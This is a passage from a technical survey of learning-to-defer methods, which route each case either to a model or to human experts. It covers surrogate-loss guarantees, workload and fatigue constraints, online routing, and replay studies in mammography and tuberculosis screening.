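If a model could represent any function, it would learn the most likely label for every case, regardless of the expert's strengths. A limited model has to trade accuracy on some cases for accuracy on others. Mozannar and Sontag illustrate this with two groups of cases, where the expert is perfect on the larger group. Suppose the model can only separate labels with a straight line, and no line works for both groups. A model trained alone compromises between the groups and may separate neither well. The system does better if the model learns only the smaller group and the router sends the larger one to the expert.

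Mozannar, Lang and colleagues (2023) found in *Who Should Predict?* that existing methods failed on problems like this even when a linear model and a linear router could together make no errors. The 2020 surrogate, for example, can fail because its label term penalises the model for missing the correct label even when the expert is right and the machine is going to defer. The shares for "defer" and the correct label can't add up to more than 1, so the lowest possible loss on such an example is 1.39, with each at 0.5. A limited model therefore uses some of its capacity on cases that it should leave to the expert.

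They also proved that, even when an error-free linear pair exists, no efficient algorithm can always find a linear pair whose error rate is meaningfully below 50%, unless the problem classes NP and RP are the same, which most theorists doubt. The proof turns a known hard problem into a deferral problem. Suppose there are two lines, the correct label is "yes" only for points on the right side of both, and the human always answers "no". The model can learn one line, and the router can use the other to send points on its wrong side to the human. An efficient method for finding such a pair would therefore also find the two lines, which earlier work had shown to be hard.

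This result concerns the worst case, and real data may be easier. Mozannar and colleagues give an exact method for linear models that hands the problem to a general-purpose optimisation program, but it works only for moderately sized datasets. For larger ones, they propose a new surrogate:

loss = −2 × log(share of the correct label + e × share of "defer")

In the example of the harmful post, when the expert is right, the shares of "harmful" and "defer" add up to 0.7. Training can increase this sum by raising either share, so the model doesn't need to learn to classify a case that it will defer. The surrogate is realizable-consistent, which means that minimising it finds an error-free pair if the chosen class contains one. This guarantee covers linear models and many neural networks. It assumes that training reaches the global minimum, which isn't certain because the loss can have several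 local minima.

On simulated data where no perfect pair existed, the lowest achievable error rate was 7.5%. With 1,000 examples, the exact method reached 11.2%, the new surrogate 17.8% and the best earlier method 21.4%.

Mozannar and colleagues acknowledge that a model that specialises in this way can perform poorly on the cases it defers. If the expert is unavailable, there may be no reliable prediction to use instead. They therefore offer a version that also trains the model on every case, although it loses the guarantee of realizable consistency.

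### Training the router afterwards

In joint training, the model and the router learn together. In two-stage training, an engineer trains the model first and then trains a router for it. Two-stage training suits a hospital that buys its model from a supplier and can't retrain it. The hospital can also replace the router later without changing the model, but the model can't adapt to the expert.

The simplest two-stage method, which Raghu and colleagues used, estimates the chance of error for the model and the expert separately and picks whichever is less likely to be wrong. With enough data and flexible models, this also leads to the best rule. Mozannar and Sontag compared it with joint training, using linear models on 200 simulated problems. Joint training was 6.4 percentage points more accurate on average, with a 95% confidence interval of 3.7 to 9.1.

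That advantage depended on a change to the loss. Mozannar and Sontag removed the label term for examples that the expert got right, so the model learned only from the expert's mistakes. This change made the surrogate inconsistent, but the consistent version did no better than separate training. Consistency was therefore a poor predictor of which method would work best with such simple models.

Mao, Mohri and Zhong (2025) treat a finished model as one more expert and train a router to choose among the experts. With one model and one human, minimizing their surrogate loss raises the router's score for whichever was right when the other was wrong. Past cases that both got right add nothing to the loss. They prove that this surrogate is consistent and realizable-consistent.

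The guarantees are narrower with three or more experts, counting the model. If only errors are penalized, the proofs require that at most one expert is right on any given case. This assumption would fail in any hospital where two competent radiologists usually agree on the correct diagnosis, though Mao and colleagues call their assumptions natural. The method may still work when the assumption fails, but the proofs don't cover that case.

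### How much the guarantees settle

Mozannar and colleagues left open whether their 2023 surrogate was also consistent in the ordinary sense. *Realizable H-Consistent and Bayes-Consistent Loss Functions for Learning to Defer* (Mao, Mohri and Zhong, 2024) proved that it is when the loss counts only errors. For losses that also count other things, such as an expert's time, the paper gives a related surrogate that replaces the logarithm with a straight line and is consistent in both senses.

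They also show that if a logarithmic surrogate from this family is within t of its lowest possible value, the system's error rate is within √(2t) of the best achievable, assuming an unrestricted model. To guarantee an error rate within two percentage points of the best, t would have to be 0.0002 or less. This is a worst-case figure, so a trained system may do much better. An engineer can't measure t directly, because the surrogate's lowest possible value on real data is unknown.

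The stronger guarantees have made little difference to measured accuracy. The 2024 paper compared six surrogates, some with both kinds of consistency and some with only one, on photographs, hate speech and predictions of reoffending. On each dataset, the best and worst accuracies differed by less than one percentage point. But on hate speech, the share of cases left to the machine ranged from 45% to 59%.

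The 2025 paper reports a larger difference on photographs of house numbers, with two simulated experts who each recognised three of the ten digits. Two earlier surrogates left the machine with 65% and 79% of the cases, while the new one left it with 27%. Accuracy was 95.9%, 95.8% and 96.1% respectively. When the machine and an expert are about equally likely to be right, the system loss is almost the same whoever decides, so the choice of surrogate can determine who gets the case. An operator could have had people decide more cases here without losing accuracy, but would not have noticed that option by looking only at accuracy.

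### Surrogates for several experts

The extra-label method extends to several experts by adding one "defer" label for each. *Principled Approaches for Learning to Defer with Multiple Experts* (Mao, Mohri and Zhong, 2023) derives a general family of surrogate losses for this setting, allowing a different fee for each expert, and proves bounds for them.

*Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer* (Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues, 2026) shows how training can go wrong even with a consistent surrogate. Suppose the top label has a probability of 0.9 and one expert is right 80% of the time. In the 2020 surrogate, the label's share settles at 0.9/1.8, or 0.50, and the expert's at 0.8/1.8, or 0.44. Now add nine more experts who always give the same answer as the first. They add no information, but the divisor becomes 9, and the shares fall to 0.10 for the label and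 0.09 for each expert. The label's share is still the largest, but a small training error can now reverse the decision. Examples that many experts get right also have a larger influence on training.

One recent correction rewards only the highest-scoring expert among those who are correct. Montreuil and colleagues proved that it lowers the scores of all the other correct experts. An expert who starts slightly behind can fall further behind with each training step, and a specialist in rare cases may never be sent those cases.

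Their alternative surrogate uses softmax only for the labels and gives each expert a separate yes-or-no output. At the surrogate's minimum, the outputs exactly match the label probabilities and each expert's accuracy. It extends Verma and Nalisnick's approach while keeping label probabilities that add up to 1. In controlled tests on photographs of clothing, it did better than the extended 2020 surrogate in all 36 comparisons. It can also train a router for a finished model if the two use separate networks.

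Another 2026 paper, *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice*, keeps the experts fixed and trains only the router. Its surrogate loss gives more weight to experts with lower costs, and a theorem bounds the excess cost of the router's decisions by how far the surrogate loss is from its minimum.

### What the guarantees assume

The training data must record the expert's answer to each case separately from the correct label. For chest X-rays, Mozannar and colleagues suggest using the consensus of three or more radiologists as the correct label and another radiologist's opinion as the expert's answer, which requires at least four readings per image. If the expert answered only some cases, an engineer can train a second model to predict the expert's errors on the rest, as Mozannar and Sontag did. Mistakes in those predictions then affect the router.

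The router can only be as good as the labels it is trained on. If a panel supplies them, an expert who correctly disagrees with the panel counts as wrong, and the router will send that expert fewer such cases. Sometimes the correct label is unavailable. A bank never finds out whether an applicant it turned down would have repaid the loan, so it cannot tell whether the loan officer was right to refuse.

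Like the guarantees for abstention, the theory assumes that future cases resemble past ones. It also assumes that the experts stay the same. *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (2026) describes a fixed pool of experts as the standard assumption, and most of this work also assumes that the router's decisions don't affect an expert's accuracy. But a radiologist who used to read every scan and now sees only the difficult ones may become more careful or more tired, and we can't tell which from records made before the change.

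Once the router is running, experts no longer judge the cases that the machine handles, so the operator stops getting the data needed to check whether an expert would now do better on them. To keep the estimate of q current, the operator would have to continue sending some of those cases to experts.

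## Theory: many experts, limited time and changing skill

The best rule for learning to defer treats each case separately, weighing the expert's chance of being right, q, against the machine's chance, p, and the consultation cost, c. It does not account for how many cases the expert already has or the length of the expert's shift. Researchers have since relaxed these assumptions, but they have tested the results almost entirely on simulated experts.

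### When reviewers run out of time

Suppose four posts arrive in an hour and the only moderator has time to review two.

| Post | Chance the machine is right | Chance the moderator is right | Gain from review |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.55 | 0.95 | 0.40 |
| B | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.10 |
| C | 0.75 | 0.98 | 0.23 |
| D | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.05 |

If there is no penalty for consulting the moderator, the case-by-case rule sends all four posts. If the moderator has time for only two, the best choice is A and C, which adds 0.63 correct decisions on average. Sending the two posts with the lowest confidence scores, A and B, adds only 0.50. With this time limit, whether the moderator sees C depends on the other posts. If two more posts like A arrived in the same hour, the machine would decide C.

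Limited time therefore acts like a consultation cost that changes with the workload. Any c between 0.10 and 0.23 would select A and C this hour, but the right value may be different next hour.

When there are several experts, someone also has to decide which expert gets each case. Researchers at the fraud-detection company Feedzai have worked on this problem for several years. *Human-AI Collaboration in Decision-Making* (Leitão, Saleiro and colleagues, 2022) points out that if one analyst is better than the others at everything, the case-by-case rule gives that analyst every deferred case. Ideally, the best analyst would take only the hardest cases, where colleagues are most likely to fail. Suppose the best analyst is right on 95% of routine cases and 90% of hard ones, and a colleague is right on 93% and 60%. If there is one case of each kind and each analyst has time for only one, giving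 the hard case to the best analyst yields 1.83 correct decisions on average, while giving it to the colleague yields 1.55.

Alves, Leitão and colleagues (2024), in *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints*, turned this into a method. One model estimates p, and a second estimates q for every pairing of a case with an analyst. An optimisation program then finds the assignment with the lowest expected cost of errors within each analyst's workload limit. The operator can change the limits for each batch without retraining the models, which matters when people work shifts and take days off. In the version in Pearson's (2024) master's thesis, *Uncertainty-Aware Systems for Human-AI Collaboration*, each analyst receives exactly the stated number of cases, so management sets the number of human decisions before anyone has looked at the cases.

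Alves and colleagues tested the method on fraud alerts with teams of nine simulated analysts, and it lowered the cost of errors by 8.4% on average. *FiFAR* (2023), a public data set for the same task, has 300 test scenarios and 50 simulated analysts, each with a chosen accuracy and bias. Feedzai also publishes OpenL2D, a program that simulates expert decisions on any table of data. Researchers can use these tools to compare allocation methods fairly, but the simulated analysts' errors follow a formula that researchers wrote, so the 8.4% is not an estimate of what a bank would save.

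### A threshold that moves with the queue

Allocating cases in batches assumes that they can wait until the batch is full, but often new cases keep arriving and waiting does harm. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues, 2026) studies a language model that answers questions and can pass any of them to a queue for human experts. The objective adds a penalty for every round that a question spends in the queue. The best policy defers a question when the expected loss from a wrong answer is greater than the penalty for asking an expert plus the penalty for the extra waiting.

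The experiments assign a penalty of 1 to a wrong answer, 0.25 to asking an expert and 0.03 to each round of waiting. The experts finish a question in 35% of rounds, so a question that joins behind three others leaves after 4/0.35, or about 11.4, rounds on average. The waiting penalty starts in the following round, so it totals 10.4 × 0.03, or 0.31. The table applies this calculation to the last question of the day, which has no later questions to delay.

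| Questions already waiting | Cost of the wait | Total cost of deferring | Defers if the answer's chance of being right is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.06 | 0.31 | 0.69 |
| 3 | 0.31 | 0.56 | 0.44 |
| 6 | 0.57 | 0.82 | 0.18 |
| 8 (queue full) | – | – | Never defers |

The policy sends an answer with a 40% chance of being right to an expert if three questions are waiting, but straight to the user if six are. Earlier in the day, a deferral can also delay later questions, and the confidence threshold below which the policy defers never rises above 0.69. The policy minimises total cost, but at busy times it gives users some answers that are more likely to be wrong than right. Whoever decides how many experts to employ therefore also sets the threshold, perhaps without realising it.

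In *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation*, Lykouris and Weng (2024) study the same problem on social media. They cite Facebook's figures of 60 billion posts a month and about 15,000 reviewers in 2023, or 4 million posts per reviewer per month. Platforms commonly send a post to review if its estimated harm lies between two fixed thresholds. Lykouris and Weng object that fixed thresholds ignore changes in the number of posts and reviewers, and that average harm can hide how much is at stake.

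In one invented type of post, half the posts do 0.1 units of harm and half do 0.1 units of good. The average is zero, so these posts are borderline and go to review, although leaving them all up would allow only 0.05 units of harm per post. In a second invented type, 95% of posts do 1 unit of good and 5% do 10 units of harm. The average post does a net 0.45 units of good, so a threshold rule could easily leave them all up, which would allow 0.5 units of harm per post. A reviewer's time is therefore ten times as valuable on the second type.

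Their rule multiplies this avoidable loss by how long people will be able to see the post, and sends the post to review if the result outweighs the delay to other posts. It estimates the delay from the number of similar posts already waiting. They measure performance by regret, meaning the extra loss compared with a benchmark that has the same capacity limits. If machines decide everything, or people review everything, the worst-case average regret grows at least in proportion to the longest time a post stays in view. Under their rule, the bound on this regret grows only with the square root of that time, so a time 100 times as long raises the bound tenfold.

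Both papers also consider the case where the machine's accuracy is not yet known. Correct labels arrive only for cases that people review, and only after the wait. If the machine does well by luck on its first few answers at some confidence level, a router that relies on the observed average may stop deferring such cases and never receive the labels that would correct its estimate. Saketos and colleagues avoid this by using a cautious lower estimate of accuracy, which rises as labels accumulate. Apart from logarithmic factors, their worst-case regret grows with the square root of the number of questions.

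They tested the method on 100,000 questions at a time from existing question sets, using two small language models. The confidence score was the share of 20 sampled answers that agreed. On medical questions, when all 20 agreed, the larger model was right 79% of the time and the smaller one 68%. A rule that treated the score as the probability that the answer was right had 20 to 65 times the regret of the best learning method. On two sets of mathematics problems, where the score was more informative, the same rule was competitive.

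Both models assume that reviewers are always right, so neither can represent a moderator who makes more mistakes while rushing to clear a backlog. Deferring to such a moderator would be less useful when the queue was longest.

### Teams with incomplete records

Choosing between experts requires an estimate of what each one is good at. Standard methods for several experts train on every expert's answer to every past case. Leitão and colleagues point out that if all n members of a team reviewed every deferred case, the team would get through only 1/n as many. Existing records are also a skewed sample. Fraud analysts, for example, see the cases on which the model was unsure, so their records provide little evidence for filling in the answers they would have given on other cases.

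Alves and colleagues' method needs only one analyst's answer per case. It trains a single model for the whole team, with the analyst's identity as an input, so what it learns from one person's errors can improve its estimates for the others. Bary and colleagues send a case to an expert when their conformal set contains several labels, and they choose the expert best suited to those labels without a trained router. They argue that teams change over time and that expert effort is better spent on new cases than on retraining.

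A new expert has no track record. One approach, learning to defer to a population, trains the router on many experts and gives it a small sample of each one's past answers alongside the correct labels. It uses Mozannar and Sontag's surrogate loss, except that the score for "defer" depends on the sample as well as the case. The router can then adjust to a new expert using a sample of that person's answers, without retraining.

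The initial training still requires many labels from many experts. *Learning To Defer To A Population With Limited Demonstrations* (Ramgolam, Carneiro and Chen, 2025) reduced the number needed by training a model to predict, from a few of an expert's real answers, whether that expert would get other cases right, and using the predictions as artificial training labels. The ten experts were simulated, and each was always right on eight of ten classes of photographs and always wrong on the other two. The test included five experts who were not used in training.

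With 100 labels per expert, the two best versions reached 88.8% and 89.1% accuracy, compared with 76.3% for the model alone and about 82% for an expert alone. A router trained on all the experts' pooled answers, without information about which expert would receive the case, reached 85.8%. The experiment used a deliberately weak model because a modern network would have left few cases where the experts could help.

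The results changed when the experts were worse:

| Classes the expert knows (out of 10) | Best router that adapts to the expert | Router trained on pooled answers |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | +12.9 points | +9.3 points |
| 5 | +4.9 points | −3.8 points |
| 2 | −0.9 points | −11.8 points |

The figures are changes in accuracy relative to the model alone. A router that never deferred would match the model, so the losses come from sending cases to people who were likely to get them wrong. Ramgolam and colleagues also found that the method needs consistent initial labels. It is harder to learn from an expert who gets some cases of a kind right and others wrong, as most people do, than from one who is reliably good or bad at them.

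### Experts who tire

People's accuracy also changes during a day's work. Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick (2026), in *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*, cite a study of 197 radiologists by Alshabibi and colleagues. The radiologists correctly cleared 82.7% of healthy mammograms in the early morning and 71.7% in the late morning. Mou and colleagues also examined records from people who had labelled small photographs online. Even among those who passed the attention checks, nine were more than ten percentage points less accurate in the second half of the session than in the first.

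Their objective sums the system's errors over every step of a session and replaces q with a value that depends on the step. Suppose the machine has a 0.90 chance of being right on a photograph, and the expert's chance on such photographs falls from 0.95 to 0.80 during the session. The best rule then defers such a photograph to the expert early in the session and leaves it to the machine later.

They tried two ways of learning this. One trains a separate "defer" output for each step. The other uses a recurrent network, which carries information forward from step to step and receives as input whether the expert's last observed answer was right. The next table gives the system's accuracy with simulated experts, each following a real annotator's accuracy curve. The last column comes from replaying the 200 answers each annotator actually gave.

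| Annotator | Router that ignores time | Separate output for each step | Recurrent network | Recurrent network's gain on real answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 454 | 90.4% | 93.8% | 93.7% | 3.8 points |
| 1004 | 91.5% | 93.5% | 93.7% | 1.8 points |
| 54 | 93.9% | 94.9% | 94.8% | 0.8 points |

The replay is the only test of drift here that uses real people's answers. The sample is small, and the gain for annotator 54 could be due to chance. Also, no router chose which cases the annotators answered. Still, the real gains are close to the simulated ones, which suggests the simulation captured the drift reasonably well.

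Most of the benefit came from knowing the annotator's usual pattern. Withholding all feedback from the recurrent network lowered performance by at most 0.36 points. Feedback mattered more when the expert unexpectedly performed worse for a while, though it added at most 0.58 points for annotator 454.

Mou and colleagues simulated a radiologist who read chest X-rays and tired over each working day. They scored the system by the probability that it ranks an X-ray with a given finding above one without it, where 0.5 is chance. Accounting for time raised the score from 0.792 to 0.837. They had exaggerated the decline in the radiologist's skill to make the methods easier to tell apart, so the size of the gain is partly due to that choice.

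In that work, fatigue depends on time. In *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation*, Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues (2026) make it depend instead on workload, the number of cases the router has sent to the expert. One of their simulated experts starts at 90% accuracy, warms up to nearly 100%, drops to 85% after 37.5% of a full session's workload and then declines towards 70%.

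The router now has to plan ahead. If one more review lowers the expert's accuracy by 0.1 percentage points on each of 40 later reviews, the expert will make 0.04 fewer correct decisions on those reviews, on average. The extra review is worthwhile only if the expert is more likely than the machine to be correct on the present case by over four percentage points. Zhang and colleagues train the router by reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error, to maximise correct decisions over the session. The operator sets a minimum and a maximum share of cases for the expert, and training penalises the router for breaching them. Limits of 55% and 65%, for example, leave the machine with about 40% of cases.

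Zhang and colleagues report higher accuracy than earlier methods at every level of coverage they compared, including with fatigue patterns that were not in the router's training data. All the experts were simulated, and their error rate depended only on workload, so they were no more likely to err on hard cases than on easy ones. They recovered fully between sessions but never during one.

When an expert tires, these routers give more cases to the machine. Mou and colleagues warn that this can reduce human oversight when the machine is also making mistakes, and recommend that experts remain able to override it. An override only helps with cases the expert sees, and a system that has almost stopped deferring may not detect that the expert has recovered. Mou and colleagues also warn that employers could use the records of each expert's accuracy to monitor staff.

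### Learning while the team changes

One remedy is to keep testing the alternatives. *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* describes a router that learns as cases arrive, while the available experts and their skills change. After each case, the router receives feedback only on whether the label or expert it chose was right, so it sometimes picks an option at random to learn about those it would otherwise neglect. It aims to keep total regret low, measured against the best fixed strategy in hindsight.

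Under the paper's assumptions, which include a simple linear model, regret over T cases grows no faster than T to the power 2/3, so the bound on regret per case halves when the number of cases rises eightfold. The main test used three simulated experts and 100,000 news articles on four topics. Each expert began with perfect knowledge of two topics and gradually moved to the other two. The system's accuracy rose during the run even as the experts changed.

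In the news test, the router made half its choices at random for the first 400 articles, about 10% by the 10,000th and about 3% by the 100,000th. A random choice could either give the article one of the four topic labels or send it to an expert. Mislabelling a news story does little harm, but a hospital couldn't give patients random diagnoses to find out how good its doctors are. It could randomize only by sending doctors some cases the machine would have kept, though this would take up some of the doctors' time.

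### When the cases change

The cases can also change, sometimes because of the system. Leitão and colleagues note that fraudsters adapt to whatever detects them. Attackers can also manipulate a router through its inputs, and *Towards Robust Human–AI Decision-Making via Learning-to-Defer* (Montreuil, 2026) develops both attacks and defences.

Estimates of p and q are both less reliable for unfamiliar cases, so comparing them is no longer a good way to choose. Pearson, Alves and colleagues (2026) argue that the system should then switch to a different deferral policy. Pearson's thesis, which has the same title as their paper, describes one way to do this. For each label, such as "fraud" or "legitimate", the method measures how typical a new case is of past cases with that label. It drops the label if the new case is less typical than, say, 98% of them. If no label remains, the method treats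 the case as unfamiliar and sends it to the available analyst with the best average record. Otherwise, ordinary learning to defer decides who gets it.

Pearson combined this with workload limits. The optimisation program assigns the cases in each batch and sets how unfamiliar a case must be to guarantee human review. This threshold depends partly on how many analysts are working, because the program can't send them more unfamiliar cases than they have time for.

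The thesis tested the approach on synthetic bank account applications modelled on real ones, with noise added to imitate changing data and simulated analysts as reviewers. Pearson and colleagues report that two versions of the approach detected fraud better than existing methods and improved calibration. The switch depends on people handling unfamiliar cases better than the model does. That is plausible for an analyst who can phone the applicant or look up information the model lacks, but tests with simulated analysts can't provide evidence for it.

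## Replays on recorded human decisions

In a replay, researchers take cases with a recorded human decision and a known outcome, run a model on them, and calculate what would have happened if a router had chosen between the model's answer and the human's. Suppose a hospital has 10,000 old mammograms (breast X-rays), each with the radiologist's decision and the patient's later diagnosis. For any confidence threshold, researchers use the model's answer where its score is high enough and the radiologist's everywhere else, then count the errors. They can compare hundreds of thresholds without putting a patient at risk. Raghu and colleagues obtained their result on retina photographs this way.

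Palomba, Pugnana and colleagues (2024), in *A Causal Framework for Evaluating Deferring Systems*, describe replays in terms of potential outcomes. Each case has two potential outcomes, which are whether the human would get it right and whether the model would. In a drug trial, researchers see only one of a patient's two outcomes, because the patient either takes the drug or doesn't. In a replay they can see both, because they can run the model on a case that a person has already decided. Deferring a case to the human adds one correct decision if only the human was right, removes one if only the model was right, and otherwise leaves the total unchanged.

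This arithmetic holds only if the outcome of one case doesn't depend on who handles the others, an assumption Palomba and colleagues state in a footnote. The assumption fails if radiologists read the remaining mammograms differently once a machine has removed the easy ones.

### Benchmarks with invented expertise

Much of the research on learning to defer uses photographs of everyday things. The usual source of human answers is CIFAR-10H, in which 2,571 online workers labelled the 10,000 test photographs of CIFAR-10. Montreuil and colleagues sampled individual workers' answers from it, so their experts' mistakes were ones that workers had actually made. Other researchers alter the answers first. *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* pooled the workers into three groups, each treated as one expert, and added errors so that each expert was knowledgeable about a different set of four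 classes.

A gain on such data shows that a method can find a pattern of expertise that researchers have put in the data. Ramgolam and colleagues found that the size of the gain also depends on how good researchers made the experts. Even the unaltered answers are poor evidence about doctors or fraud analysts, because labelling a photograph of a cat requires no training and the workers had no information beyond the picture.

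### Two thresholds in German breast screening

Breast screening is better suited to replays because programmes keep radiologists' decisions and record later diagnoses. *Combining the strengths of radiologists and AI for breast cancer screening* (Leibig, Brehmer and colleagues, 2022) used about 1.2 million examinations from eight German sites. The researchers developed the model on data from six sites and tested it on 2,793 cancers and 80,058 normal examinations from the other two, weighted to match the real screening population. The company Vara funded the study and employed several of the researchers.

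The model gives each examination a score from 0 to 1, and the router has two thresholds. The router clears examinations that score below the lower threshold as normal, marks those above the upper one as suspicious, and keeps the radiologist's recorded decision for those in between. Leibig and colleagues set both thresholds on separate data. In their main setting, 97% of cancers in that data scored above the lower threshold and 98% of normal examinations scored below the upper one.

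The next table shows results at the two new sites. Sensitivity is the share of cancers found, and specificity is the share of healthy women correctly cleared.

| Arrangement | Sensitivity | Specificity | Normal examinations the machine clears |
|---|---|---|---|
| One radiologist | 87.2% | 93.4% | None |
| Model alone | 84.6% | 91.3% | 91.3% |
| Two thresholds, main setting | 89.8% | 94.3% | 63.0% |
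| Two thresholds, least work for radiologists | 86.8% | 95.9% | 73.8% |
| Two thresholds, most cancers found | 93.3% | 91.0% | 44.5% |

The model alone was worse than a radiologist on both measures, but the main setting beat both the model and the radiologist. The router gave the model only the examinations where its score was extreme, and on those it was better than radiologists. The last two rows use the same model with different thresholds. The threshold that finds more cancers also raises the share of healthy women wrongly marked as suspicious from 4.1% to 9.0%.

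Leibig and colleagues included only cancers that the two radiologists in the German programme had found between them, so 87.2% is the share of those cancers that one radiologist found. The replay can't show whether the machine would have caught cancers that both radiologists missed. It also compares the router with a single radiologist before the conference that settles disagreements, so it doesn't establish an improvement on the whole programme.

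The simulation also differs from the product that Leibig and colleagues propose because it treats the machine's confident answers as final. With the product, radiologists would receive a prefilled normal report to accept or change, and a warning if they were about to clear an examination that the machine had flagged as suspicious. They might correct some of the machine's errors, but also reject correct warnings. *Improving breast cancer screening workflows with machine learning* (Xi and Golden, 2026) describes a later reader study in which panels of readers overruled the machine on 93 cancers it had correctly flagged.

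### How CoDoC learns where to defer

Leibig and colleagues searched for thresholds that gave good overall results. CoDoC (Complementarity-Driven Deferral to Clinical Workflow) instead estimates whether clinicians or the model are more accurate at each score. It is a two-stage method that leaves the diagnostic model unchanged. Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues developed it at Google and DeepMind and described it in *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis via complementarity-driven deferral* (2022). *Nature Medicine* published the work in 2023.

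For each past case, CoDoC needs the model's score, the clinician's opinion and the true diagnosis. It doesn't need the image. It learns the deferral region in four steps:

1. It divides the past cases into four groups, according to whether the patient had the disease and whether the clinician reported it.
2. It estimates how the model's scores are distributed in each group, smoothing the result so that a few unusual patients don't dominate.
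3. At each score, it uses these distributions to calculate the clinicians' advantage over the model. The operator chooses how heavily to weigh missed disease against false alarms.
4. It defers at every score where the advantage is positive.

Suppose that, for cases the model scores near 0.4, clinicians have been right 92% of the time and the model 85%. If all errors are weighted equally, CoDoC defers those cases to clinicians. If clinicians have been right 99.0% of the time at scores near 0.02 and the model 99.5%, CoDoC lets the model decide. CoDoC usually defers cases in a middle band of scores, while the model clears patients below the band and reports disease above it.

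Smoothing matters when disease is rare. If no past case scored between 0.62 and 0.70, every threshold in that gap fits the records equally well, so a simple search chooses among them arbitrarily. With large sets of past cases, CoDoC and the simple search gave almost identical results. At a New York hospital, where the router had only 26 cancers to learn from, CoDoC did better on new cases.

### What CoDoC achieved on old records

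The main test used mammograms from 25,856 women at two English centres, taken between 2012 and 2015. In the UK, two readers examine each mammogram, with a third opinion if needed. The researchers counted the 414 cancers that biopsies confirmed within 39 months, including some that readers had missed. This long follow-up makes all the sensitivity figures look low. They also tested CoDoC on records from two American providers, where one radiologist reads each mammogram. Each cell of the table gives sensitivity, then specificity.

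| Records | Clinicians | Model alone | CoDoC |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK, two readers | 67.6%, 96.1% | 64.9%, 93.9% | 68.3%, 96.9% |
| New York hospital | 96.7%, 84.5% | 86.7%, 70.0% | 96.7%, 90.9% |
| US community centre | 50.0%, 88.0% | 48.3%, 86.3% | 50.0%, 91.2% |

The headline result is 25% fewer false positives than UK double reading at the same false-negative rate, with 66% less work for clinicians, measured as a drop from 2.1 to 0.7 readings per woman. Based on the specificities in the table, the reduction in false positives is smaller, from 3.9% of healthy women to 3.1%. This is a drop of about a fifth, or about 200 fewer false positives among these women.

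Another version deferred to one reader instead of two and used only 15% of that reader's time. It was superior to double reading only in specificity, although Dvijotham and colleagues describe its accuracy as superior. It found 64.4% of cancers, compared with 67.6% for double reading, or about 13 fewer of the 414. Their statistical test counted a sensitivity as "non-inferior" if it was within five percentage points, which in this group is about 20 cancers. A hospital might accept that loss to save so much labour, but it should know that "non-inferior" allows for it.

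In New York, CoDoC cut human readings by 53%. Only about 30 of the test examinations showed cancer, so missing one would have lowered sensitivity by more than three percentage points. The model was less accurate at the community centre, where patients came from a population it had not been trained on, but a router trained on local records still outperformed both the model and the radiologists. As few as 40 local cases were enough for some improvement.

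In the UK data, the model performed poorly on women over 70, often flagging healthy ones. CoDoC, which routes cases by the model's score, deferred more of these women's mammograms even though it had no information about age. It recovered much of the lost accuracy but still did no better than the human reader for this group.

### When no router would have helped

The most informative failure came in the tuberculosis test, which used chest X-rays from 23,954 people at three screening centres in Dhaka to choose who needed a laboratory test. The researchers combined radiologists with each of five commercial AI products in turn. Compared with using the AI alone, CoDoC raised specificity by 1.7 to 5.0 percentage points for three of the products, without a significant loss of sensitivity. It did not improve on the other two, which were much better than the radiologists.

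Dvijotham and colleagues then checked whether a more flexible router could have succeeded. They allowed it up to ten separate deferral bands and trained it on the test cases themselves, which would be invalid in an ordinary evaluation. For the two strongest products, even this router barely improved on the machine alone, so no rule that used only either product's score could have gained much from the radiologists' recorded opinions.

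An operator can run the same check before paying for a triage system. If the check shows no room for improvement, using scores to route cases to people won't improve accuracy, and keeping people involved requires another reason, such as accountability. A router with more information, such as the patient's history, might still identify cases where a radiologist would do better.

All of these results were calculated from old data. *Developing reliable AI tools for healthcare* (Dvijotham and Cemgil, 2023) calls the research "purely theoretical" and describes no use of CoDoC with patients.

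### Later replays in screening

RSNA's *AI Hybrid Strategy Improves Mammogram Interpretation* (2025) describes a Dutch study by Sarah Verboom and colleagues that adds a separate estimate of uncertainty to the routing decision, because a model's probability of cancer can be overconfident. They set the thresholds on half of 41,469 past examinations and tested them on the other half. The model decided 38% of the examinations without a radiologist. The combined system found 6.6 cancers per 1,000 examinations, compared with 6.7 for double reading, and called back almost the same share of women for further tests. In 19% of those callbacks, no radiologist would have seen the mammogram before the woman was called back.

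How much mammogram reading an AI system can take over depends on how many missed cancers a screening programme will accept. *Possible strategies for use of artificial intelligence in screen-reading of mammograms* examined this by replaying 122,969 Norwegian examinations that an AI system had scored from 1 to 10. Treating scores of 1 to 5 as normal and leaving the rest to two radiologists halved the reading and lowered detection only from 0.61% to 0.60%. When only examinations with a score of 10 went to radiologists, detection fell to 0.53%, or about 100 fewer cancers.

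Similar calculations exist for other diseases. *AI enhanced diagnostic accuracy and workload reduction in hepatocellular carcinoma screening* compares four simulated strategies for reading liver ultrasound, the best of which reduced radiologists' workload by 54.5%.

Google's more recent work on UK screening uses the machine as a second reader, so a person still reads every mammogram. Xi and Golden estimate that this arrangement would cut human readings by 46%. CoDoC's 66% reduction came from different data, but the difference gives a rough idea of how much extra human reading it takes to keep one person on each case. Hospitals have also begun to test full triage on current patients. Allegretto reports in *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload* that cancer detection and callbacks both rose by about 15% in one such study.

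### Language models that screen research papers

Replays also work for text, such as the thousands of abstracts that researchers have to read to find relevant studies for a medical literature review. *Multi-AI Model Triage in Literature Reviews Concentrates Human Review* (Witkowski, Martin and colleagues, 2026) ran three language models on 26,778 records from five reviews that people had already screened. When all three models agreed to keep or exclude a record, the system followed their decision. When they disagreed, it sent the record to a person.

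The three models agreed on 48% to 79% of records, depending on the review. In two reviews with precise criteria, the models decided 57% to 62% of records, and the workflow kept at least 99% of the relevant studies (a recall of at least 0.99). The results were worse in a review of genetic tests for cancer, where many records were relevant. People had kept 38% of the records that all three models excluded.

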